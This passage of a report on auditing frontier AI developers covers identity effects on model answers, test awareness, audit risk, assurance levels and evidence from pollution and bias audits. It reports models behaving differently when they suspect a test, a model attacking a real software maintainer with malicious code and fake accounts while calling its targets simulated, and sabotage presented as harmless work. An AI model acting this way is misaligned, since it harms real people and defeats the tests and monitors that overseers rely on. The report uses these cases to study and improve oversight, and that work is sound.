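| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | +4.0 percentage points |
| How often it refused borderline requests outright | Little or none |

Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also 7 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to treat another well-known person's that way. The invented employees shifted confidence and grading in the same direction as the famous people, but by less.

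The researchers repeated the comparison between Askell and ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered the confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The effect wasn't consistently larger or smaller in newer models, but most of them mentioned the user much less in their reasoning. Recognition of the user had appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces and 64% of GLM-4.6's. For the latest Claude and GPT models the figure was below 3%, although the user's identity still affected their answers. Among the newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

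If a model's reasoning doesn't mention the user's identity, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the model ignored it. When the researchers turned reasoning off in one experiment, most of the effect on Claude's confidence remained, so written reasoning can't be the only cause.

The averages in the table probably overstate the effect on a typical task, because the team tried several tasks in a pilot and expanded only those with a detectable effect. Tasks with clearer answers showed no effect in the pilot. Outright refusals hardly changed, so an auditor who counted refusals of fraud requests would probably have got a similar result using another name. Long tasks, which give a model more opportunities to adapt to the user, remain untested.

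### A model that recognises a test

Evaluators have worried for some time about models recognising when they are being tested, and Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. A later incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) showed how hard this makes it to interpret test results.

In July 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated hacking challenge while the model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

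The institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) in October. The researchers replayed the attack without a real internet connection and included up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even though it usually said when asked separately that an attack would harm a real person. Auditors therefore shouldn't treat asking a model what it would do as a substitute for testing it.

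Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, didn't attack in any of the replays. But newer Claude models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in an alignment test, and this awareness generally led them not to attack. The investigators think this awareness may explain part of the improvement. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the newer models' results.

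Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 40% of tests, the auditor measures an attack rate of 6%. If the next version recognises 90% of tests but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1%. The new version looks safer, but both versions would attack 10% of the time in real work that didn't resemble a test.

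The auditor could count only the tests that the model didn't appear to recognise. This would give the right answer here, but in practice a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The tests it doesn't recognise may also differ from the others in ways that affect whether it attacks.

Transluce found that newer models mention evaluation less, which appears to contradict the institute's finding, but the two teams used very different tasks. Transluce mostly asked short questions, while the institute put models in the middle of a long hacking exercise. How often a model mentions being tested in one setting is evidently a poor predictor of how often it will in another.

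Test awareness doesn't always make models behave better. Mythos 5 repeatedly justified attacking its targets by claiming they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. That seems right, because the people Mythos 5 dismissed as simulated were real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

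### Unannounced tests and records of real use

Auditors can make their queries harder for a company to single out by using ordinary accounts and giving no warning. Regulators often can't do this because, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, current practice requires them to notify the company in advance. Unannounced tests are also impossible for an unreleased model that only the company can provide. And an anonymous account doesn't stop a model from recognising an artificial scenario by its content.

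Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors can't trust testing environments alone and need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". The most direct way to do this is to read records of real use. In the example at the start of this section, an auditor who read 300 random fraud requests from customers would expect to find 15 that the chatbot had helped with.

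Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". A model has no customer records before its release, and records of past use won't show what it will do with tools it gets later. Records also reveal a harm only after it has happened, which is too late if the harm is serious enough.

Chiodo's method is better for measuring how often a released system fails, but Steinhardt's objection is decisive when someone has to approve a new model. Releasing a model in stages is a partial compromise, because the first few users provide real records before everyone else gets access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying more on staged release and live monitoring, while keeping tests before release. This approach still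 wouldn't be acceptable for a failure that must never happen.

Records also have to be complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A random sample can't include records that nobody collected, so auditors should check a company's records against an independent source, such as billing data or computing logs.

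Auditors should also search for harmful actions, not only suspicious reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

### Matched comparisons and evidence from inside the model

In Transluce's design, auditors measure adaptation directly by sending the same requests under two conditions and comparing the results. The conditions could be an auditor's account and a customer's account, or a known researcher and an invented person. If a system approves about half of all requests, the auditor needs roughly 1,600 independent requests in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same requests in both conditions generally reduces this number.

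A matched comparison can reveal only the effect of what the auditor varied. If the model recognises both versions as tests, it may behave equally well in each, and the auditor will find no difference. One version should therefore be as close to real use as possible, for example a continuation of a real user's session.

Auditors with enough access can also read the model's reasoning. In a separate study, UK AISI looked at cases in which Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage it had already begun. In 65% of them, the sabotage appeared in its reasoning, but its answer presented the work as harmless. Since Transluce found effects that didn't appear in the reasoning, an auditor may need to examine the model's internal calculations as well.

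Anthropic does this for its own models. An AI judge reviews readings of a model's internal state from each test and decides whether test awareness influenced a concrete choice. It concluded that this had happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a good objection, because the 43% would hardly matter if the model only became more polite when it suspected a test, but the test results would be badly misleading if it would otherwise have attacked someone.

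An auditor could check whether a model behaves better because it detects a test by weakening the internal signal associated with being tested and then running the same tests again. If harmful actions rose from 1% to 8%, the original result was probably too favourable. But weakening the signal might have damaged the model in some other way, so the auditor should repeat the tests with an unrelated signal weakened by the same amount. If harmful actions stayed at 1% in both cases, that would be encouraging, though the auditor might have weakened the wrong signal.

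## Turning partial evidence into a stated conclusion

An AI auditor may finish with dated logs, interview notes, some tests that found no problems, and a suspicion that the model recognised the tests. The insurer who commissioned the audit still wants a conclusion. Accountants face a similar problem when they check a sample of a company's records and then give an opinion on all of its accounts. AI auditors can borrow much of their approach, though parts of it depend on experience that nobody has with AI yet.

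### The audit risk formula

Financial auditors want to limit the chance that they will approve accounts containing a serious error. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has a model that splits this chance, called audit risk, into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For a developer's claim that it tested every model before release, inherent risk is the chance that the claim would be false if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks would fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would then miss it too. The auditor can directly change only detection risk.

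Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05/(0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. If the company's checks are worthless, control risk is 1 and the limit falls to 6.25%. PCAOB's *AS 1101*, a US standard for financial audits, likewise calls for more evidence when an error is more likely.

These judgements can affect how many tests an AI auditor has to budget for. To detect a failure rate of 1%, the auditor needs 207 independent tests for a detection risk of 12.5% and 276 for a detection risk of 6.25%. An auditor who thinks the company's checks catch half of its problems can therefore accept the higher detection risk and run a quarter fewer tests.

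That kind of saving is hard to defend for AI. Even for established kinds of audit, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), treats these risks as matters of professional judgement that auditors can't measure precisely. Accountants can at least draw on many years of past audits. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI developers' claims are false or how often their own staff notice, so an auditor who sets control risk at 0.5 because the safety team seems competent is mostly guessing.

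Multiplying the three risks also assumes that they are independent. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reports that many critics dispute this assumption and argue that ignoring the dependence can bias the result. The criticism probably applies to AI companies, since a developer that keeps poor records is more likely to miss its own mistakes and is also harder to audit. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a control risk of 0.2 and a detection risk of 5%, and the other half are careless, with 0.8 and 20%. The averages are 0.5 and 12.5%, so the formula gives an audit risk of 5%, as before. But the audit risk is actually 0.8% for careful developers and 12.8% for careless ones, an average of 6.8%. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) therefore recommends that auditors judge each risk in light of the others.

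A reader with a clean report needs to know how often clean reports are wrong, which is a different figure from the 5%. Out of 1,000 claims with the original risks, 400 would be false and the auditor would miss 50 of them. If all 600 true claims also got clean reports, 50 of the 650 clean reports would be wrong, or 7.7%.

The formula is still useful for planning, because it directs effort towards the claims a company checks least well. An auditor who can't defend figures for inherent risk and control risk can set both to 1, which leaves a detection risk of 5%. An AI audit report would mislead readers if it presented any of these numbers as measurements.

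### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors usually state a level of assurance instead of a number. *ISAE 3000* defines two levels for work on subjects other than past financial results, such as sustainability or compliance with a law.

Reasonable assurance means that the auditor has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor can then state the conclusion positively, as in "the developer tested every model before release". For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, perhaps relying more on questions to staff and looking at fewer logs. The auditor then states the conclusion negatively, as in "we saw nothing to make us believe that the developer released an untested model".

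A hurried reader could easily think these two sentences mean the same thing. The IAASB therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the auditor's work and to warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. The summary matters because limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance.

One report can give different levels of assurance about different claims. The auditor might give reasonable assurance about the test dates, because the logs record them, but only limited assurance that managers read the results before each release. This suits AI audits because the evidence is often much better for some claims than for others.

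An auditor can't make up for a vague criterion by offering a lower level of assurance. Under *ISAE 3000*, a criterion that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance. If nobody has defined "safe", writing "we saw nothing to suggest that the model is unsafe" doesn't solve the problem.

*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article by KPMG practitioners in Compact, recommends that reports separate procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as testing the system's outputs directly, from those that support limited assurance, such as reviewing documents and controls. This helps readers see which procedure supports which conclusion, but the type of procedure alone doesn't determine the level of assurance. Ten direct tests of a chatbot provide very little assurance about fraud, while reviewing a complete set of reliable logs could provide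 reasonable assurance about when tests took place. The level of assurance for a claim should depend on how likely the auditor's combined procedures are to miss a problem with it.

### Qualified conclusions and disclaimers

When auditors find a serious problem, or can't get the evidence they need, they modify the conclusion. These are the main possibilities under *ISAE 3000* for the claim that a developer tested all six of its models before release:

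| What the auditor finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Staff tested all six models in time | Unmodified: the claim is correct |
| Staff tested one model a week late | Qualified: the claim is correct except for that model |
| Staff skipped most of the tests | Adverse: the claim is wrong |
| The logs for one model are missing | Qualified: the claim is correct except for any problem with that model |
| The company won't show the auditor any logs | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion, or withdraws |

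The choice of conclusion depends on how much of the claim the problem affects. If the auditor knows that a test was late and is also missing some logs, the report has to describe both problems. Otherwise, a company could withhold a few documents to make a known failure look like only a gap in the evidence.

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. How strong that evidence is depends on why companies refuse. Suppose 10 of 100 developers have skipped tests and 8 of those 10 refuse to show their logs, while 18 of the other 90 refuse because they worry about confidentiality. A refusal then raises the probability that a developer skipped tests from 10% to 31% (8 of 26), but most of the developers that refuse ran their tests. With numbers like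 these, the auditor should disclaim a conclusion and publish the refusal and the company's reason for it, so that the insurer can decide whether to take the risk.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more information and relies less on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor assumes | A conclusion the auditor could reach |
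|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks of queries to versions of one system, with some internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that this system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| 2. Moderate | Months of partial access to model internals, with company records and interviews across several teams | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and staff followed the release rules for this model |
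| 3. High | Years of access to any model, record or relevant member of staff, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| 4. Very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

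The scope widens too. A level 1 auditor examines one system and can say little about the rest of the company. They might notice a glaring gap between a policy and the documents, but they would probably miss a model that nobody mentioned. A level 2 auditor also looks at the company's broader practices and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked test results, though not sophisticated fraud. Level 3 covers everything the company does. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think that when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can wouldn't rely on a level 3 audit. They suggest level 4 may be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

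They call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and in January 2026 they expected it to become achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4, which were not yet feasible, might become so in 2027 if large investments began soon.

Audits don't always fit one level. METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on staff interviews and internal records, as a level 2 audit would, but METR couldn't test the unreleased models as part of it. A single level for the whole audit would hide this difference, so it would be better to give each main conclusion its own level, as *ISAE 3000* allows, and to state the access and assumptions behind it.

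### Building the conclusion as an argument

A safety case shows how the evidence leads to the conclusion, whereas an assurance level describes only how thoroughly the auditor looked. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The UK formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now use them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The developer normally writes the safety case, and the auditor checks it.

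*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that releasing an AI system doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk. This claim has two subclaims: the system wouldn't make attackers who use conventional methods more dangerous, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. The argument divides each subclaim further until the parts rest directly on evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step. Until someone refutes a defeater, the step it undermines and every claim that depends on that step count as unsupported.

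An auditor can use the same structure for a narrower conclusion. Suppose the auditor wants to conclude that a developer tested five of its six models before release and the sixth a week late. The probabilities here are invented:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main doubt | Chance it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer released only six models | Release calendar | It may have given another model to a few partners | 5% |
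| The test dates are right | Logs | Somebody may have edited them | 2% |
| Staff tested the versions that customers received | An engineer's account | The engineer may misremember | 8% |

The doubts about the three subclaims (5%, 2% and 8%) add up to 15%, so the auditor can be at least 85% confident that all three are true. If the doubts are independent, the auditor can instead multiply the confidence levels, which gives 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.92 ≈ 86%. Adding the doubts gives a valid lower limit even when they are not independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods.

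Now suppose the insurer wants to know whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Good test results would support a conclusion about this only if the tests measure that ability. If there is a 40% chance that they don't, the lower limit falls from 85% to 45%. Perfect evidence about the releases, dates and versions would raise it only to 60%. An auditor therefore shouldn't average strong evidence about dates with weak evidence about the test, because a conclusion that needs both can't be more certain than the weaker of the two.

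An argument with many components needs very high confidence in each one. For a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, Barrett and colleagues calculated that each would need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. They doubted that anyone could achieve this for claims about an uncertain future. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could help. If two independent tests each had a 40% chance of being misleading, there would be a 16% chance that both were. But safety tests often share weaknesses, so an auditor would have to show that these two tests don't.

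The numbers are also easy to misuse. An author who lists ten doubts may appear less confident than one who lists three, even if the second didn't look for the other seven. An auditor should use the numbers to decide which doubt to investigate next, not to rank companies. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that estimating confidence could improve a safety case even when the estimates were hard to defend.

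Feakins and colleagues worry more about the timing of safety cases. They argue that work on frontier AI has concentrated on testing a finished model just before release. Aerospace engineers judge a plane's safety by the decisions made throughout its design to prevent accidents, as well as by its test results. A safety case that a company writes at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves, without scrutiny, a decision the company has already made.

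This criticism is convincing, and the auditor can check whether it applies by comparing the dates of early drafts with the dates of important design decisions, and by asking staff what they changed because of the safety case. If they changed nothing, the document is probably just a justification. The auditor should also have people outside the company search for defeaters, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, because the developer has a strong interest in reaching the conclusion.

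### What the report should contain

Besides the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, readers of a report based on limited evidence need to know what would change the conclusion. These entries are for the imaginary audit of weapons tests:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence sought and not obtained | The company refused to show the auditor its emails about the late test, citing legal advice |
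| Assumptions | The release calendar is complete; the auditor didn't compare it with computing records |
| Dissent | One of the four auditors thought the late test justified an adverse conclusion |
| The company's response | The company says that it had restricted the model to 50 customers until the test was finished |
| When the conclusion lapses | On 30 June 2027, or earlier if the company replaces its testing policy |
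| What triggers a new review | A new model, a skipped test or a serious incident |

An auditor who lists missing evidence should also say which conclusions depend on it, as METR did for redacted material in its November assessment. The finding that the test was late doesn't depend on the missing emails, but they might have shown whether a manager knew.

If one auditor in four disagrees, the evidence can probably be read in more than one way, and the insurer would want to know that. Auditors may be reluctant to publish dissent because it makes them look unsure. *ISAE 3000* already requires them to record in their files how they dealt with information that conflicted with their conclusion on a significant matter, so publishing the most important of these conflicts would take little extra work.

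AI audits differ most from financial audits in what happens after the report. Under *ISAE 3000*, the auditor has no duty to carry out further procedures once the report is dated. Brundage and colleagues want an AI audit's conclusion to lapse when its assumptions stop holding, which requires somebody to notice the change. The contract should therefore require the company to report relevant changes and should include payment for the auditor to check for unreported ones.

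Auditors need to review different parts of a company on different schedules. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examining training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for constantly changing things such as a model's behaviour. For evaluators who work inside a developer, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That seems reasonable because audit reports quickly become outdated.

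Deciding which changes matter is harder, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. If every change ended an audit's validity, a company that updated its software daily would never have a valid audit. If only a new model did, the company could give an old model dangerous new tools without a review. The auditor and the company can agree in advance on a list of changes that matter, such as new tools, weaker filters, wider internal permissions and new groups of users. The audit still needs a fixed expiry date, because many small changes, none of them on the list, can add up to a large one.

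### Rewriting an overconfident sentence

Suppose the auditor's draft contains this sentence:

"The developer has a robust testing programme, and its models can't help anyone make a biological weapon."

The auditor has compared six logs with a release calendar and interviewed an engineer. This is decent evidence about when the tests happened, but no evidence about what the models can do. A better version would be:

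"The developer's logs show that it ran its biological weapons test before release on five of the six models released between January and September 2026, and a week after release on the sixth. We relied on the developer's list of releases, and we did not assess whether the test measures a model's ability to help make a weapon."

The new version replaces "robust" with a count that readers can judge. It gives a time period, an exception and a source, and leaves out the claim about what the models can do. The auditor also shouldn't write that the developer "tests its models before release", because the present tense suggests that the testing will continue. Compact's article similarly advises auditors to state whether a system met the criteria at the time and to avoid implying certainty about the future.

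The longer version is harder to quote, so a company's press office may shorten it to "independent audit confirms safety testing". The auditor can make this less likely by writing an accurate short version, such as "five of six models tested on time; quality of the test not assessed". The contract can require the company to use that wording whenever it mentions the audit.

### Will readers mistake assurance levels for safety ratings?

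Brundage and colleagues explain that the audit levels describe how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. But a company that has passed a "level 3" audit sounds safer than one that has passed a "level 1" audit, and many people who see the label will never read the explanation.

Readers could understandably mistake a high level for a sign of safety. Brundage and colleagues mostly use favourable conclusions as examples, because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes. A company with something to hide would also probably avoid a deep audit if it could. Both effects would make high levels more common among safer companies. But Brundage and colleagues also recommend higher levels for the most advanced developers, whose systems may be the most dangerous. A high level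 could therefore reflect good safeguards or a riskier company, and readers can't tell which from the label.

Without the labels, readers might give three weeks of queries as much weight as two years of monitoring, so it seems better to keep them but always print the level with its conclusion. Readers are unlikely to mistake "Level 2: one of six tests was late" for a safety rating, but they might if a badge said only "Level 2". Auditors could also replace the numbers with phrases such as "checked against the company's records" or "based on the company's own statements", which are longer but describe the evidence directly and don't sound like a score. Before choosing a format, auditors could show several versions to insurers and customers and ask how safe they think the company is. If people rate a company as safer when only the level changes, the format needs more work.

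## Testing whether audits achieve their aims

An insurer can read a carefully worded audit report, file it, and go on insuring the developer on the same terms. An audit regime reduces harm only through a chain of events, which can break at any point. For a law that requires bias audits of hiring tools, the chain has five links:

| Link | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|
| Employers obey the duty | A list of every employer the law covers, and how many of them got an audit |
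| The auditor does the work | Records of the data and calculations, not only a signed report |
| The findings are true | A second, independent measurement of the same tool |
| The employer acts on them | Changes to the tool or its use, compared with employers that had no audit |
| Harm falls | How applicants fare, compared with how they would have fared without the audits |

Counting audits tests only the first two links, and neither very well. Eight hundred reports would be a good result if the law covered 1,000 employers but a poor one if it covered 20,000. An auditor can also produce a report without measuring anything.

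The losses at each link multiply. Suppose employers commission audits for 60% of biased tools, and auditors really do the work in 90% of these cases. They detect the bias half the time, employers try to fix half of what the auditors detect, and 80% of the fixes work. The regime then repairs 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 11% of biased tools. Auditing every biased tool would raise this to 18%. Leaving coverage at 60% and raising the detection rate to 90% would raise it slightly more, to 19%, but a regulator who only counted audits wouldn't notice any improvement.

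Companies can also skip links in the chain from an audit to a reduction in harm. An employer that expects an audit may fix its tool beforehand or stop using it, and neither change would appear in the auditor's findings. Measuring harm directly, as well as checking each link, is therefore worthwhile.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on the later links comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit,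 but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
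- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

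Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the backchecks showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the backchecks showed only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. The reduction can't be due entirely to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one. These firms could evidently find violations but chose not to report them under the old system.

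About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution again and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. The worst polluters accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a truthful audit report could be very expensive mainly for the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or ordered its electricity cut off when its own inspectors found a reading slightly over a limit. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator did one or the other over 70% of the time.

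The experiment therefore tests the last three links, though it measured emissions, not illness. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

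Over the two years, plants submitted 327 audits under the new system and 330 under the old one, so anyone who judged the reform by counting audits would have concluded that it did nothing.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is some evidence that the bonuses mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonuses began, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who faced no backchecks could keep the higher fee and still not take the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't randomly assigned. A regulator who copied only the central fund shouldn't expect the same results.

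Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This shows that a government was willing to adopt the idea outside an experiment, but not that the effect on pollution lasted. The researchers warn that auditors and backcheckers might eventually collude.

### What carries over to AI

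AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, because AI developers and employers usually choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's rules already required auditors to hold certificates, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed their certificates to be revoked for false reports. Similar rules for AI auditors may achieve little if nobody repeats their work.

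Repeating an audit is harder for AI than for pollution. Pollution has a numerical limit, and the typical backcheck took place ten days after the pollution audit. Two auditors of a chatbot may define safety differently, and they also face the usual problems of replicating an AI audit. A backcheck would therefore need the first auditor's full records, and it should include some new tests as well as exact repeats.

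A regulator could run a version of the Gujarat experiment on hiring tools. It would let some employers choose their own auditors and assign auditors to the others at random, and an independent team would repeat a sample of the audits in each group. If false clean reports fell from 29% to about 5%, as in Gujarat, the team would need to repeat roughly 40 audits per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they fell only to 17%, the team would need about 190 per group, which a large city could also manage.

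There are far too few frontier developers to randomize across them, but a regulator could select claims at random within each audit. Suppose an auditor has confirmed 60 of a developer's claims, and a second team checks 20 of them. If the second team confirms all 20, the 95% upper bound on the first auditor's error rate is still about 14%, but that is much better than no measurement. This design would test whether the findings are true, but it couldn't show whether paying auditors differently would make developers behave better.

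### Naming companies in public

Gujarat's plants responded to a regulator with strong powers, but many AI audits rely only on publicity. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) studied what publicity achieved after an early audit, *Gender Shades*. That audit had found gender-classifying software less accurate for darker-skinned women and had publicly named IBM, Microsoft and Face++. Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named.

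Raji and Buolamwini report that all three companies named in the audit released updates within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group.

This is evidence about whether companies act, and the speed and size of the changes make it plausible that the publicity mattered. But the first audit hadn't measured Amazon or Kairos, the comparison companies, so they might also have been improving, from an even worse starting point. The named companies may already have been working on updates. They also knew which test they had failed, and could have improved on similar photographs without improving as much for real users. These possibilities are hard to rule out with only five companies, chosen deliberately.

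The products are long out of date, but auditors could use an improved version of the design. They could test eight current products, send each company its results privately, publish the results for four chosen at random, and test all eight again six months later. Every company would learn about its product's faults, so any difference between the groups would come from the publicity.

### Which audits lead to action

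*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of audits. The researchers collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and examined examples of work by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. For each kind of auditor, they looked for documented changes to the system, the company or the law resulting from the audits.

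They found that only some audits led to such changes, and they judged journalists' audits the most consequential. Journalists' investigations contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. Another investigation led to the abolition of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients. Civil society groups also had successes, often in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to disability support in Idaho. The consequences of academic audits were often unclear, at least when the researchers published, and those of most of the consultancies' work were unclear or unstated.

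Auditors seem to have had more influence when they named a specific target and asked for specific changes. Birhane and colleagues contrast such audits with one that HireVue commissioned from a consultancy to examine its hiring tools. HireVue defined the scope, and critics found the result too general to support any particular demand. HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a civil liberties group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, so little of the change can be attributed to the audit.

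The ranking of auditors is less reliable than the individual cases. Journalists publicise what their work achieves, while consultancies usually owe their clients confidentiality. Suppose 40% of consultancies' audits lead to changes but only a tenth of those changes become public, while 10% of journalists' audits lead to changes and all of them become public. Observers would see results from 4% of the consultancies' audits and 10% of the journalists', even though the consultancies' audits led to changes four times as often. Journalists may also choose scandals that victims, lawyers and politicians are already pursuing, and some of those systems would have changed without an audit.

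The paper doesn't use a comparison group to separate these explanations. It also concludes that the type of auditor is not the main influence on an audit's impact, and that the audit's goals, target, design and communication can matter more. This conclusion seems a better guide for designing audits than the ranking, since a consultancy can also make specific demands if its contract allows. The contract should also let the auditor return and publish what the company changed.

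An audit inside a company can also stall for ordinary organisational reasons. In a 2022 account of Mökander's year at AstraZeneca, he and the philosopher Luciano Floridi concluded that the main difficulties were familiar ones in running a large organisation. The company had to get decentralised departments to apply the same standards, decide what the audit covered, communicate with staff, manage the resulting changes, and find a way to measure outcomes.

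This evidence concerns the second link, whether an audit can get done. It suggests that a designer should settle the scope and find out who is responsible for each system before choosing tests. The evidence comes from one company that volunteered for an audit and funded the research, so a reluctant company might present different obstacles. The case also doesn't show that the audit made the company's AI safer, which is understandable because measuring outcomes was one of the difficulties.

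### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 also relied on publicity. Employers have to publish their bias audits, so that applicants can avoid biased tools and employers have a reason to choose fairer ones. Several teams have since studied what happened, and together their results cover most of the steps between publishing an audit and these intended effects.

#### How many employers complied

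For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports from 391 employers, and for the notices that tell applicants about a tool, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

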